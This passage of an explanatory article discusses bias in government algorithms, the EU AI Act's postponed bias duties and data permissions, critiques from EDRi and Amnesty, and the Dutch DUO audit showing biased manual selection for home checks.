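Appeals can also help groups unequally. Suppose a city wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups, and everyone who appeals succeeds. If 40 people appeal in one group and 10 in the other, 60 and 90 wrong flags remain. The appeals helped 50 people but created a gap between the groups that wasn't in the model's results. Several of Weerts's interviewees wanted better complaints procedures, but her report gives no figures on how many wrong decisions such procedures correct. An agency could collect these figures by recording who appeals, who succeeds and why.

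### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate bias in their data, as Tim Peute of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights explains in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*. High-risk systems include many of those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

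These duties do not apply yet, so there is no evidence of whether they reduce bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that one reason for the delay was to give companies time to obtain technical standards that explain how to comply.

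The amended EU AI Act also addresses the shortage of data on groups. Its *Article 4a* allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, only when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* describes a wider permission that also covers organisations using high-risk systems and the providers and users of other AI systems. When Weerts wrote her report in January 2026, the permission applied only to high-risk systems.

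The digital-rights group EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the changes weaken or complicate the safeguards on sensitive data. It welcomes the decision to keep fundamental rights impact assessments, which require some organisations to consider a system's effects on people's rights before using it. But it worries that letting organisations refer to their existing data-protection assessments could narrow the new ones to privacy.

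Access to group data would supply only one of the four things in the table of cases. A provider could learn each applicant's ethnic origin and still not know whether the labels were right, as in the two worlds of the health example. Peute similarly concludes from Weerts's report that regulators should look beyond a bias test to the setting in which people use the system.

### Not building the system

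The College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, states that an organisation may not use an algorithm that selects a protected group too often without justification, if nobody can find a solution. The Dutch Staatscommissie (state commission) reported in 2026 that public bodies often present profiling as a technical choice, without an explicit democratic decision about whether it is desirable.

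Amnesty International goes further and wants the Dutch government to stop using algorithms for purposes such as fraud detection. Weerts told Cursor that she partly agrees but is "still an engineer at heart", and thinks careful use should be possible in some cases. She also questions whether it is worth the money, because an agency that pays for the model, its maintenance and the necessary experts might do better to spend the same amount on preventing fraud.

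Abandoning a model removes its errors but not those of the people who take over. DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, checked whether students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home really lived away from home. An audit cited by Weerts found that when staff chose by hand whom to visit, they picked students with a non-European migration background six times as often as students of Dutch or other European origin. An agency that abandons a model could instead choose some of its checks at random. This would give every student the same chance of being picked for those checks and produce the unbiased sample the agency would need to build a later model or decide never to build one.
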